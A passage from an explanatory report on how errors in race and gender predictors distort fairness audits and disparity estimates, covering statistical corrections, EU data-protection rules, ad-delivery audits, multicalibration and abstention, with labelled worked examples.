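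The method is riskier when errors come from a specific combination of attributes rather than from each attribute separately. For example, Genderize.io misgendered Chinese women far more often than either Chinese men or women overall. If a test included only a few Chinese women, the regression would probably underestimate their error rate.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 groups with no real gaps, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but it makes real gaps harder to detect. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) provides methods for testing many groups at once, which can bound each group's gap or flag groups whose gap exceeds a tolerance, such as five percentage points.

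An audit that finds no gap in errors between groups does not prove that a predictor is fair. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) bases certification on whether the confidence intervals include a gap of zero. When an audit covers few people, the intervals are wide and will often include zero, so an unfair model could pass.

Himmelreich and colleagues describe this as a choice about the burden of proof. Suppose a model must be at least 80% accurate for every group, and it is right about 15 of the 20 people tested in one group. Their "optimist" presumes the model is fair and would pass it, because its true accuracy could easily exceed 80%. Their "pessimist" presumes the model is unfair and would fail it, because the data don't show that its accuracy reaches 80%. The pessimist's rule suits platforms that restrict people's accounts, because a company could pass only by testing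 enough people from each group.

They also criticise *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* for multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population, which makes the test more lenient for small groups. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The gap is 0.7, and multiplying it by 0.01 gives 0.007, which passes if the limit is 0.01. If the auditor recruits more members of the group until it makes up 2% of the data, the result is 0.014 and the same model fails. The rule therefore discourages auditors from collecting the data they most need.

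### Finding causes and publishing results

Once auditors have found a gap, they can check the three sources of error separately. If the gap shrinks when self-reports replace perceived labels in the test, the labels were partly responsible. If it shrinks after retraining on more people from the affected group, the training sample was too small or unrepresentative. To check for weak signals, auditors can compare the predictor with the best possible predictor using the same inputs, as Pipal and colleagues did for Chinese names.

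A published audit should give the number of people in each group and the counts of correct, wrong and missing predictions, so that readers can calculate other measures. It should also state the model version, threshold, test dates, recruitment method and response rate. Very small groups create a privacy problem, since a row for one elderly Vietnamese man on a small forum might identify him. The auditor may have to publish results for broader groups and give other researchers controlled access to the detailed results.

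### A survey of Twitter's gender guesses

Few outsiders have compared a platform's guesses about its users with what those users report about themselves. Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues did so in *Gendering algorithms in social media* (2021), using an online survey that they shared on Twitter from May 22 to 26, 2020. They asked adults about their gender and sexual orientation, told them how to find the gender recorded in their Twitter settings, and asked whether it was correct.

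There were 109 respondents, and Twitter had the wrong gender for 19% of them.

| Respondents | Share misgendered |
|---|---|
| Straight men | 8% |
| Straight women | 16% |
| Gay men | 25% |
| Bisexual men | 20% |
| Bisexual women | 25% |
| Non-binary people (2 respondents) | 100% |

The 19% is not a reliable estimate for all Twitter users. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues acknowledge that LGBTQIA+ people seemed overrepresented, possibly because of the researchers' Twitter networks or because the topic appealed to people who had been misgendered. If misgendered users were more likely to respond, the survey overestimated the error rate. The comparison between gay and straight men could also be wrong if being misgendered increased gay men's likelihood of responding more than straight men's.

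The groups were also small. If Twitter misgendered 2 of 25 straight men and 5 of 20 gay men, hypothetical counts chosen to match the published percentages, the confidence interval for the 17-point gap would run from about −5 to +40 points. Even a random sample of this size would therefore be compatible with no difference.

The survey could also have underestimated Twitter's errors, because the settings page could show a gender the user had entered instead of Twitter's guess. Only 24% of respondents said they had not given Twitter their gender, while 15% said they had and 61% did not remember. Of the 16 who said they had, 15 found the recorded gender correct. Leaving out these 16 raises the error rate to about 22%. If half of those who did not remember had also entered their gender, and Twitter had recorded it correctly for all of them, about a third of its actual guesses would have been wrong.

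The survey shows that Twitter misgendered some of its users. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues report that the system used only the categories male and female, so the result for the two non-binary respondents follows from its design. The survey provides only weak evidence that Twitter misgendered gay men or straight women more often than straight men, and the researchers called for a larger study.

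A better version would invite the owners of a random sample of accounts to a survey about account settings, without mentioning misgendering. It would ask for people's gender before they looked up the gender Twitter had listed for them, and include only accounts for which Twitter confirmed that it had inferred the gender. About 75 straight men and 75 gay men would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 8% and 25%. Detecting a difference between 8% and 12% would take almost 900 people in each group.

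### Access to sensitive data

An auditor needs data on people's race to compare a predictor's errors by race. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts racial or ethnic origin and sexual orientation among its "special categories" of data, which organisations may use only under extra conditions. Gender and age are not among these categories, as Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out. A platform can therefore compare errors for women and men under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but must meet the extra conditions to compare errors for Black and White users.

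Until July 2026, the EU's AI Act explicitly allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, while a deployer uses it professionally. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this permission to all providers and deployers of AI systems. It came into force on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

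The new Article 4a allows the use of special-category data only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. For systems that are not high-risk, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The organisation must pseudonymise the data (replace names and other identifiers with codes), apply other state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, restrict access and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. EU data protection authorities had asked for a narrow scope and strong safeguards in January, National Law Review reported.

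For most demographic predictors, Article 4a permits testing for bias but explicitly does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems will have to test for it, but the Omnibus postponed that duty to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The conditions also make independent audits difficult. Article 4a forbids other parties from accessing the special-category data, so a platform relying on the article could not give users' race labels to a university to check its results. An outside auditor who neither provides nor deploys the system cannot rely on the article either. The Act excludes systems developed and used only for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so academics testing their own research predictors would probably have to rely on the GDPR's separate rules.

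Those rules may change. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that EU member states had agreed their negotiating position on October 21 for a separate "data omnibus", which would weaken some data protection rules. The omnibus was not yet law.

Outside auditors can ask volunteers to report their race, share a copy of what the platform has inferred about them, and explicitly consent to the use of both. The platform never needs to receive the self-reported race data, but the auditor has to find enough volunteers who resemble other users. Some auditors predict people's race with another model instead of asking them, but that model's errors can distort the audit.

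## How prediction errors distort studies and audits that rely on them

Researchers often need to know people's race or gender when it hasn't been recorded, so they use predictions instead. Some want to measure differences between groups, such as men's and women's support for a policy. Others want to know whether another system, such as an advertising platform, treats groups unequally. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* inferred researchers' gender and origin from their names because asking so many people was not feasible. The law can also limit data collection. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires fair treatment regardless of race but restricts the collection of racial data.

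Errors in the predictions carry over into the results, and a larger sample does not remove them.

### Errors unrelated to the outcome

In the simplest case there are two groups, and the predictor's mistakes have nothing to do with the outcome under study. Members of A whom it labels B have the same average outcome as other members of A, and the same holds for B. Suppose 30% of A and 20% of B support a policy, a true gap of 10 points. The people labelled A are a mixture of both groups, and so are the people labelled B:

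measured support in A = precision for A × 30% + (1 − precision for A) × 20%

measured support in B = precision for B × 20% + (1 − precision for B) × 30%

Subtracting B's figure from A's gives

measured gap = true gap × (precision for A + precision for B − 1)

The labellers in an earlier invented example recorded 30% of B as A and 2% of A as B, with a precision of 96.7% for A and 79.5% for B. Their labels would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 10 × (0.967 + 0.795 − 1) = 7.6 points. With random guessing, the two precisions add up to 100%, so the measured gap would be zero.

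Precision depends on base rates, so the same predictor can shrink the same gap by different amounts in different places. The invented predictor has 95% recall for A and 30% for B. Where B makes up 20% of users, its precision is 84% for A and 60% for B, and a 10-point gap appears as 4.4 points. Where B makes up 10%, its precision is 92% for A and 40% for B, and the gap appears as 3.2 points. An analyst comparing two such cities could conclude that the groups disagree more in the first, although the true gap is the same in both.

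If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, an analyst can correct the measured gap by dividing it by the same factor (7.6 ÷ 0.762 ≈ 10). This requires knowing the precisions in the target population, and it magnifies random error along with the gap.

### Errors related to the outcome

The formula fails when the users a predictor mislabels differ from the rest of their group. In another invented example, a platform has removed posts by 40 of 100 users in group A and 50 of 100 in group B. A predictor mislabels 20 users from each group, so it still counts 100 users in each. The removal rates an auditor measures depend on which 20 users in each group were mislabeled.

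| Removed posts among the 20 mislabelled members of A | Among the 20 mislabelled members of B | Rate for users labelled A | Rate for users labelled B | Measured gap (true gap: 10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 42% | 48% | 6 points |
| 12 | 7 | 35% | 55% | 20 points |
| 6 | 11 | 45% | 45% | None |
| 4 | 14 | 50% | 40% | 10 points in the wrong direction |

The top row matches the formula because the mislabelled users had posts removed at the same rate as their groups. The predictor is equally accurate in the other rows, but the gap doubles, disappears or reverses.

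Prediction errors in real data are likely to follow patterns that distort measured gaps between groups. BISG, which predicts race from surnames and census data, often mistakes Black people in richer neighbourhoods for White, so the people it labels Black are poorer than Black people in general. This can exaggerate a racial gap in loan approvals. *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies of lending in which inaccurate predictions overstated disparities. Similarly, many of the women whom name-based tools label as men are Chinese, so a measured citation gap between men and women could partly be a gap between Chinese authors and others.

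Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a predictor suits a particular study. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier work by Awasthi and colleagues, who built several predictors with accuracies between 82% and 85% and used each to measure another model's fairness. Some of these measurements were more misleading than others, depending on whom the predictor misclassified.

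### Single labels and probabilities

Many predictors produce probabilities, which leaves the analyst a choice. One option is to give each person the most likely label and compare the labelled groups. The alternative, *weighting*, counts a person with a 70% probability of being Black as 70% of a Black person:

estimated rate for a group = sum of (probability × outcome) ÷ sum of probabilities

Weighting people by their predicted probability of belonging to each group uses more of the available information than assigning each person to a single group. If the probabilities are calibrated, weighting gets the size of each group right, but it can still get the gap between groups wrong when comparing the share of people who have an outcome.

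Suppose 200 users, all Black or White, each have one of two surnames. Of the 100 users with the first surname, 90 are Black, and of the 100 with the second, 10 are Black. A platform has removed posts by 76 users with the first surname and 44 with the second. Labeling each user with the more common race for their surname gives removal rates of 76% for Black users and 44% for White users, a gap of 32 points. Weighting each user by the probability that they belong to each race gives a rate of (0.9 × 76 + 0.1 × 44) ÷ 100 = 72.8% for Black users and 47.2% for White users, a gap of 25.6 points.

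Which figure is closer to the true gap depends on how the platform chose which posts to remove. If moderators knew users' race and removed posts by 80% of Black users and 40% of White users, regardless of surname, the totals would be 76 and 44. The true gap would be 40 points, and both methods would understate it. If software chose posts using only surnames, Black and White users with the same surname would be equally likely to lose a post. The true gap would then be 25.6 points, so weighting would be exactly right and single labels would overstate the gap.

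Chen, Kallus and colleagues proved the general rule in 2019, in a theorem that McCartan and colleagues restate. For two groups and a very large sample, with accurate probabilities,

error of the weighted rate = −(average covariance of group and outcome among people with the same inputs) ÷ group's share of the population

The covariance is positive when members of the group have the outcome more often than other people with the same name and address. In the moderator case, the covariance is 0.036 for both surnames. Black users are half the population, so the weighted rate is too low by 0.036 ÷ 0.5 = 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points (72.8% instead of 80%).

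Weighting is therefore unbiased if the outcome is unrelated to group among people with the same predictor inputs. This is plausible when a manager decides the outcome after seeing only names and addresses on paper applications, or when an algorithm decides it from inputs the predictor also uses, but it is implausible for most social outcomes. If one group has a higher rate of the outcome than the other at every combination of inputs, weighting always understates the gap, while assigning each person a single label can understate or overstate it.

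Without an assumption about how the outcome arises, an analyst can only calculate a range, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou have advocated. In the example with two surnames, between 66 and 86 of the 100 Black users could have had posts removed. That leaves between 54 and 34 White users, so the true gap could be from 12 to 52 points. A range this wide may not help much in judging how serious a disparity is, but here it does show that one exists.

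### Recovering the gap from surnames

McCartan and colleagues replace the assumption behind weighting with a different one. They assume that surnames tell an analyst nothing more about the outcome once race, location and other recorded characteristics are known. Among White voters in one area, for example, those called Smith should be as likely to join a party as those called Thomas. In the surname example, this gives two equations:

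0.9 × Black rate + 0.1 × White rate = 76%

0.1 × Black rate + 0.9 × White rate = 44%

The solution is 80% and 40%, which are the correct rates if the moderators acted on race. Real data contain thousands of surnames, and solving the equations directly can produce impossible rates, such as −5%. The researchers' method, BIRDiE, avoids this by starting with a predictor's probabilities and an estimate of each racial group's rates. It then revises each person's probabilities using their outcome. If 80% of Black voters and 40% of White voters were Democrats, a Democrat's probability of being Black would rise from 50% to 67%. BIRDiE re-estimates the rates from the revised probabilities and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing.

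The team tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to register as Democrats. Weighting by BISG probabilities gave an estimate of 24.1 points. Assigning each voter a single racial label gave 32.5, even though the labels were right for about 80% of voters. Two versions of BIRDiE gave 47.9 and 48.5. Across all parties and racial groups, BIRDiE's error was about a third as large as with single labels and a quarter as large as with weighting. Most of the improvement was for Black and White voters, while all the methods did about equally well for Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters. Using more precise addresses made little difference.

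Weighting works better in some cases. When Dong and colleagues examined voter turnout by race and income, weighting by probabilities closely reproduced the results from self-reported race, but using single labels did not. Once names and addresses are known, race may add less information about turnout than about party membership, but an analyst without self-reported race cannot check this directly.

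BIRDiE's assumption fails when people react to names. It would be a poor choice for measuring whether Twitter users reply rudely to people with Black-sounding names, because the name itself affects the outcome. In the surname example, it would estimate a 40-point gap even if the software had acted on surnames alone and the true gap was 25.6 points. The assumption can also fail because of national origin, since "Asian" covers people whose surnames and incomes both vary by country of origin. McCartan and colleagues suggest adding an approximate ethnic origin for each surname and checking whether the estimate changes. The test of BIRDiE used registered names and addresses, which few social media profiles provide.

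### Counting the members of each group

Some studies need only the size of each group, such as the number of Black authors in a field. Assigning each person the most likely label can undercount a minority even when every probability is accurate. If 1,000 people each have a 30% probability of being Black, about 300 of them are Black, but this method counts none.

A stricter cut-off can make this worse. In *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022) used census and mortgage data to infer the race of American authors in Web of Science, a database of academic papers. They found that cut-offs undercounted Black authors and overcounted White ones. With a 90% cut-off, every version of their method severely under-represented Black authors, according to the paper's 2021 preprint. A cut-off keeps the people whose names most strongly indicate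 one race, and Black and White Americans share many surnames. The researchers concluded that nobody should use cut-offs to infer race. However, they did not know how the authors identified themselves, so they measured the undercount against another estimate, the sum of the probabilities from family names.

Dong and colleagues compared predicted race labels with voters' self-reports. They studied a commercial file of more than 261 million American voters from TargetSmart, which supplies data to campaigns and researchers. In North Carolina, the number of voters labeled Black was 28.2% lower than the number who had described themselves as Black, a shortfall of over 400,000 people. The labels also undercounted Native American voters by 32.8%, Asian voters by 20.1% and Hispanic voters by 14.9%, and overcounted White voters by 10.1%. Of the 28.2-point shortfall for Black voters, 16.3 points came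 from inaccurate probabilities and 11.9 from converting the probabilities to labels.

The undercount also varied by place. BISG-like predictors use location, so a Black voter in a mostly White area gets a lower probability of being Black than a voter with the same name in an area with more Black residents. Assigning each voter the most likely race exaggerates this difference. A study of whether mostly White counties make voting harder for Black residents could therefore miss many of those residents.

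To correct the totals, the team added up the probabilities for each group to estimate its size, then assigned labels to match those sizes while keeping as many likely labels as possible. If the probabilities of being Black add up to 300 and there are only two groups, the method labels the 300 people most likely to be Black as Black. The table shows the results in North Carolina. The error in group sizes is the sum of the differences between each group's labelled and self-reported share.

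| Rule for assigning labels | Accuracy | Error in group sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely label | 84.4% | 15.0 points |
| Matching the statewide totals | 84.1% | 7.4 points |
| Matching the totals in each county | 83.4% | 7.4 points |
| Random draw from each person's probabilities | 77.6% | 7.4 points |
| Only labels with a probability of at least 80% | 92.8% of those labelled | 35.2 points |

The strictest rule looks the most accurate because it leaves out 32.1% of voters. Matching halves the error in group sizes and barely reduces accuracy, but 7.4 points of error remain because matching cannot correct the inaccurate probabilities. The estimated gap between groups can also be wrong when the group totals are right, as in the invented example of removed posts, where the predictor counted both groups correctly in every row.

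### Audits of ad delivery

Platforms decide which users in an advertiser's chosen audience see an ad, and outsiders can test those decisions only by buying ads. Auditors target two ads at the same audience, perhaps for jobs that mostly employ different racial groups, and compare the share of each ad's viewers who are Black. They run both ads at once to control for who is online and what other advertisers pay. The platform reports totals instead of individual viewers, so auditors have to build audiences from people whose race they know, usually from the few states that record it in voter files.

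Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied what happens when auditors use predicted race. They applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters with a 50% cut-off. Of the people it labelled Black, 47% were White and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it labelled White, 14% were Black.

The team proved that if the platform delivers ads without regard to race, these errors create no false gap on average. If the platform favours one race, the errors make the gap look smaller. Suppose the audience has equal numbers of Black and White people, and one ad reaches 5.7% of the Black people and 7.3% of the White people, while another reaches 6.5% of both. Measured with true race, the Black share of viewers would differ by 6.5 points between the ads. Measured with predicted race, it would differ by about 2.2 points, according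 to the study's formulas and error rates. In an audience of 10,000, each ad would have about 650 viewers, enough to detect a 6.5-point difference but not a 2.2-point one.

Imana and colleagues' correction uses the predictor's known error rates and the platform's totals to estimate how many Black and White people saw each ad. In simulations, it detected skew that the uncorrected audit missed. But a correction that triples a measured gap also triples the chance variation in it. They modelled only the expected error, so the simulations do not show how often the corrected test would find skew in a fair system.

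Their proof also depends on the platform responding to true race, independently of BISG's errors. They consider this plausible for Meta because its delivery system uses detailed behavioural data. If a platform relied mainly on location, which BISG also uses, predicted labels could overstate the skew, as single labels did when the software used only surnames. An audit with predicted race may still correctly identify the direction of the skew. Imana and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Uber users in which predictions overstated some racial gaps and understated others, but could still help show which group was worse off.

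Platforms that audit themselves face the same problem. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta uses BISG with a 50% cut-off to measure racial skew in its housing, employment and credit ads. Imana and colleagues could not tell whether Meta accounts for BISG's errors.

### Reducing bias with predicted attributes

Most methods for making a model fairer require each person's demographic group. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* tests six of them with predicted groups. One of its three datasets contains Twitter posts by 736 American politicians, and the task is to predict their party without favouring men or women. The researchers ran each method with the politicians' true gender and with guesses from three gender predictors, which were right for 83% to 88% of men but only 57% to 68% of women.

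The fairness score is the ratio between the two genders' rates of receiving the favourable prediction. A score of 1 means equal rates, and 0.8 is a common minimum. With no method applied, the score was 0.52. The table shows scores averaged across the three gender predictors.

| Method | How it works | Score with true gender | Score with predicted gender | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact remover | Makes the inputs look alike across groups | 0.843 | 0.679 | 0.164 |
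| Exponentiated gradient reduction | Trains the model under a fairness constraint | 0.894 | 0.727 | 0.167 |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains the model so that a second model cannot guess the group | 0.862 | 0.679 | 0.183 |
| Reweighting | Gives under-represented groups more weight in training | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.201 |
| Resampling | Changes how many examples each group has | 0.899 | 0.691 | 0.208 |
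| Threshold optimizer | Sets a separate probability threshold for each group | 0.939 | 0.708 | 0.231 |

The researchers found that the disparate impact remover was the least sensitive to errors in predicted gender on all three datasets. They recommend it when a predictor is only about 75% accurate. However, its score fell little partly because it was low to begin with. With predicted gender, it tied for the lowest score on the Twitter data, while exponentiated gradient reduction had the highest. The test set held only about 147 politicians, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

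All six methods improved on the original model, even with predicted gender, and barely changed the accuracy of the party predictions. But although all six met the 0.8 minimum with true gender, none did with predicted gender. The researchers could detect this failure because they scored the results against true gender. A company that had only predicted gender would have to score its model with those predictions too, and might wrongly conclude that the model had passed.

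### When the same words identify the group and drive the system

Audits of systems that process text have a further problem if the auditor predicts people's groups from the same text. Suppose a platform has 200 Black and 800 White users, and 80 of the Black users and 20 of the White users write a certain slang word. Moderation software removes posts by all 100 of these users and nobody else. The true removal rates are 40% for Black users and 2.5% for White users, a gap of 37.5 points. If the auditor's predictor labels everyone who uses the word as Black and everyone else as White, the auditor would report that the software removed posts by 100% of Black users and no White users.

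The predictor's precisions are 80% and 87%, so the simple formula gives an expected measured gap of 25 points, smaller than the true gap. The measured gap is actually 100 points because the same word determines both the label and the outcome. The predictor labels the 120 Black users who do not use the word as White.

Weighting would solve the problem in this example. If the auditor knew that 80% of the people who use the word and 13% of everyone else are Black, the weighted rates would be the correct 40% and 2.5%. This works because the software uses only the predictor's input. A language model responds to far more of a text than one word, and an auditor cannot list everything that influenced its output.

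*Polarization by Default* shows how hard such an audit can be to interpret. Its researchers asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to choose 10 posts from sets of 100, showing them only the text. To find out whose Twitter posts the models favoured, they relied on two labelling models' guesses about the gender, politics and minority status of 279 authors. They recorded an attribute as "unknown" unless the two labelling models agreed.

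Politics showed the clearest pattern. Authors labelled left-leaning wrote 17.9% of the available posts, and their share was about 9 points higher among the chosen posts. The share written by authors labelled right-leaning fell by 4.2 points from 43.4%, and the share written by authors with unknown politics fell by 5 points. But authors get a political label only if their posts sound political, so a left-leaning author who posts about football is probably labelled "unknown". The recommending models often favoured posts about news and social issues, so part of the advantage of authors labelled left-leaning could come from the fact that they post about politics.

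Right-leaning authors also had to reveal their politics to get a label, yet their share still fell, so a preference for political topics cannot explain the whole result. When the researchers asked for posts that would interest a general audience, the share of news posts fell by about 4 points, but the share by right-leaning authors still fell by more than 10. The models therefore seem to favor left-leaning text over right-leaning text. It is less certain how much this affects left- and right-leaning people in general. If the models treat authors alike when their posts show no politics, the gap between all left-leaning and all right-leaning authors would be smaller than the gap between the labelled ones.

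The results for race are weaker still, and the researchers call them exploratory. The author's minority status was unknown for 48.4% of the posts. The models chose fewer posts by authors labelled as non-minority and more by authors whose status was unknown, while the share by minority authors hardly changed. Without knowing how many of the unknown authors belong to minorities, nobody can tell whether minority authors gained or lost.

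## Reducing unequal errors, and the case for not predicting

Class balancing changes what a predictor learns, but many researchers use commercial tools that they cannot retrain. They can still change how they use a tool's output by setting different thresholds for different groups, correcting the probabilities, or leaving users unlabelled when the prediction is uncertain. None of these remedies adds information about the users a predictor gets wrong.

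### A separate threshold for each group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed choosing a separate threshold for each group. One version of the method aims for *equal opportunity*, or equal recall in every group. To apply it to a gender predictor, an analyst takes users who have reported their race and gender, measures recall for women of each race at many thresholds, and picks a threshold for each race so that recall is equal. The invented example below has 1,000 women and 1,000 men of each race.

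| Users | Threshold | Women labelled as women | Men labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Black | 50% | 70% | 10% |
| Black | 30% | 90% | 40% |

Lowering the threshold for Black users correctly labels 200 more Black women but misgenders 300 more Black men. With calibrated probabilities and two categories, lowering the threshold from 50% creates more errors than it removes, because the users newly labelled as women are more likely to be men. Equalising the errors for men as well can require random thresholds, which may give different labels to two Black users with the same predicted probability.

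The analyst also has to know which users are Black. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias remedies, describes a toolkit, OxonFair, that uses inferred groups when the true groups are unknown. A gender predictor would then depend on a race predictor with unequal errors of its own. If the race predictor recognised 60% of the Black women in the example, and those it missed were no harder to classify by gender than the rest, recall for Black women would reach 82% instead of 90%. In the earlier test on politicians' tweets, the threshold method lost more than any of the other five when researchers replaced true gender with predicted gender.

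When a classifier predicts gender, separate thresholds for women and men cannot equalise recall between them, because the analyst would need to know each user's gender to choose the threshold. The analyst can only move the single threshold, which reduces errors on one group and increases them on the other.

Using one threshold for all races avoids guessing anyone's race, but *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) proves that it cannot generally equalise precision across groups, even when the probabilities are calibrated in every group. With calibrated probabilities, a group's precision is the average probability of its users above the threshold. If most White users above a 50% threshold have probabilities near 90% and most Black users above it have probabilities near 60%, the positive labels will be right about 90% of the time for White users and 60% for Black users.

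*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that, for a variety of fairness conditions, the best thresholds depend on only one number per group, even when groups overlap. Ten yes-or-no attributes therefore require ten numbers, rather than one for each of up to 1,024 combinations.

### Calibration across overlapping groups

An analyst can also correct the probabilities themselves. Calibration within each racial group is a weak requirement, because a predictor that gave everyone their group's base rate would meet it. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced a stricter one called *multicalibration*, which requires calibration in every group on a long list of possibly overlapping groups. For a gender predictor, the list might include users with Chinese names, users who write about programming, and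 users who do both. Apart from small exceptions, every group and every probability p must satisfy

|p − share of women among the group's members given p| ≤ α

where α is the largest error the analyst will tolerate.

The method starts with an existing predictor and a sample of people whose gender the analyst knows. Suppose the predictor gives 1,000 users a 30% probability of being women, and 300 of them are women. The probability is right overall, but 200 of these users have Chinese names, and half of those 200 are women. The method raises their probability to 50%. It then checks the other groups again. Only 25% of the remaining 800 users are women, so this check shows that 30% is too high for them, and a later step lowers it. The method stops when no group on the list has an error above α.

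The process has to end because each correction reduces the predictor's squared error, which cannot fall below zero. Moving the 200 users from 30% to 50%, for example, cuts their average squared error by 0.2² = 0.04. This is also why multicalibration, unlike separate thresholds, loses almost no accuracy. It does not equalise error rates, because equal error rates conflict with calibration when base rates differ.

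The main cost is data. The number of labelled people that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved sufficient grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) ÷ (α^5.5 × smallest group's share^1.5)

Going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles this number. Halving the smallest group's share multiplies it by 2.8, and halving α multiplies it by 45. The amount of data needed therefore depends much more on how small the groups are and how precise the corrections must be than on how many groups are checked. However, the basic method's computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups.

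The correction works only for groups that the analyst can identify from the predictor's inputs. A gender predictor can be corrected for users with Chinese names, but not for Chinese women specifically, because gender is what it is trying to predict. A user called Zhang Wei may get a probability of 50% instead of 30%, which is more accurate but still does not reveal the user's gender. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration also cannot repair unfair data or make up for having too few examples from a group.

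Tests of multicalibration's practical value have given mixed results. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration methods more than 45,000 times on tables, text and images, with 10 to 20 groups per dataset. On tables of personal characteristics, the methods did not improve calibration for the worst-calibrated group when applied to simple neural networks, which were already fairly well calibrated across groups. They helped more with large image and language models, but needed careful tuning and plenty of data. Ordinary calibration sometimes did nearly as well.

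In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report better results from a method they built at Meta. Engineers name characteristics such as age and country rather than listing groups. Decision trees search for combinations of these where the probabilities are wrong and correct them in repeated rounds, stopping when results on held-out data get worse. On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56%, compared with 12% for the next-best method. Its lead was much smaller on groups that researchers had specified in advance, 54% against 51%.

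Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models. In live tests, it outperformed an ordinary calibration method on 24 of 27 models. But the main production figures measure overall performance, so they do not show how much MCGrad reduced errors for particular demographic groups.

These methods normally need accurate labels. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tests whether weak labels, which are less informative, could replace them. In its simulation, the estimates improved steadily with sample size, but the researchers knew exactly how the weak labels related to the true ones, which someone using strangers' guesses about race rarely knows.

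### Leaving uncertain users unlabelled

Abstention usually makes the remaining predictions more accurate on average, but it can widen the accuracy gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. The tasks were not demographic and included recognising hair colour and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In each dataset, models relied on a misleading clue, such as a person's gender when predicting hair colour, and did badly on groups for which the clue was wrong.

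As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. In the sentence task, abstaining on half the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. The worst group's accuracy fell in the hair-colour task, and on the other three datasets it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

An invented example with 100 users in each group shows how this happens. The predictor abstains whenever it is unsure.

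| | Sure and right | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong | Sure and wrong | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 93% |
| Group B | 15 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 33% |
| Both | 85 | 40 | 40 | 35 | 63% | 71% |

Abstention removes the predictions in the two middle columns, which include most of the mistakes in group A but most of the correct answers in group B. Jones and colleagues treated the confidence scores of wrong answers as negative. They proved that if a group's scores then follow a bell curve or a similar symmetrical shape, abstention raises the group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Demographic predictors are often less than 50% accurate for small groups, and a likely example is Black Americans whose surnames are more common among White people.

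Abstention also leaves out more people from some groups than from others, as it did with Asian marathon runners. Sebo and colleagues warn that this can distort estimates of gender gaps.

Jones and colleagues got better results by first training models to minimise error in the worst-performing group. Letting these models abstain then improved accuracy at similar rates across groups, though small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires group labels only during training. It can correct a model's reliance on misleading clues, but it cannot recover information about gender that is lost when a Chinese name is written in Latin letters.

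Lockhart and colleagues suggest that tools should report whether an unknown name is rare, in which case more data might help, or common but shared between groups, in which case more data would not. Reporting a shared name as unknown also respects people who chose it because it does not indicate a gender.

### Asking people directly

People who report their own gender or race can use their own words, decline to answer and correct their answer later. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, consider self-reporting more accurate and more ethical than inference, but impractical for large historical collections, whose authors may be dead.

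Surveying living people is difficult too. Lockhart and colleagues got their 14% response rate after emailing 139,882 addresses up to three times, without offering payment. Of those who took part, 2.9% skipped the question about race and 5.9% described themselves in their own words. A race predictor would have assigned many of these people a category they had not chosen.

A survey with a low response rate can be less accurate than a predictor. Suppose 40% of a field's authors are women, and 16% of women but only 12% of men answer a survey. Women would then make up 47% of respondents. A predictor that misgendered 7% of women and 2% of men, roughly the rates for genderize.io among the scholars, would estimate the share of women at 38%, closer to the true 40%.

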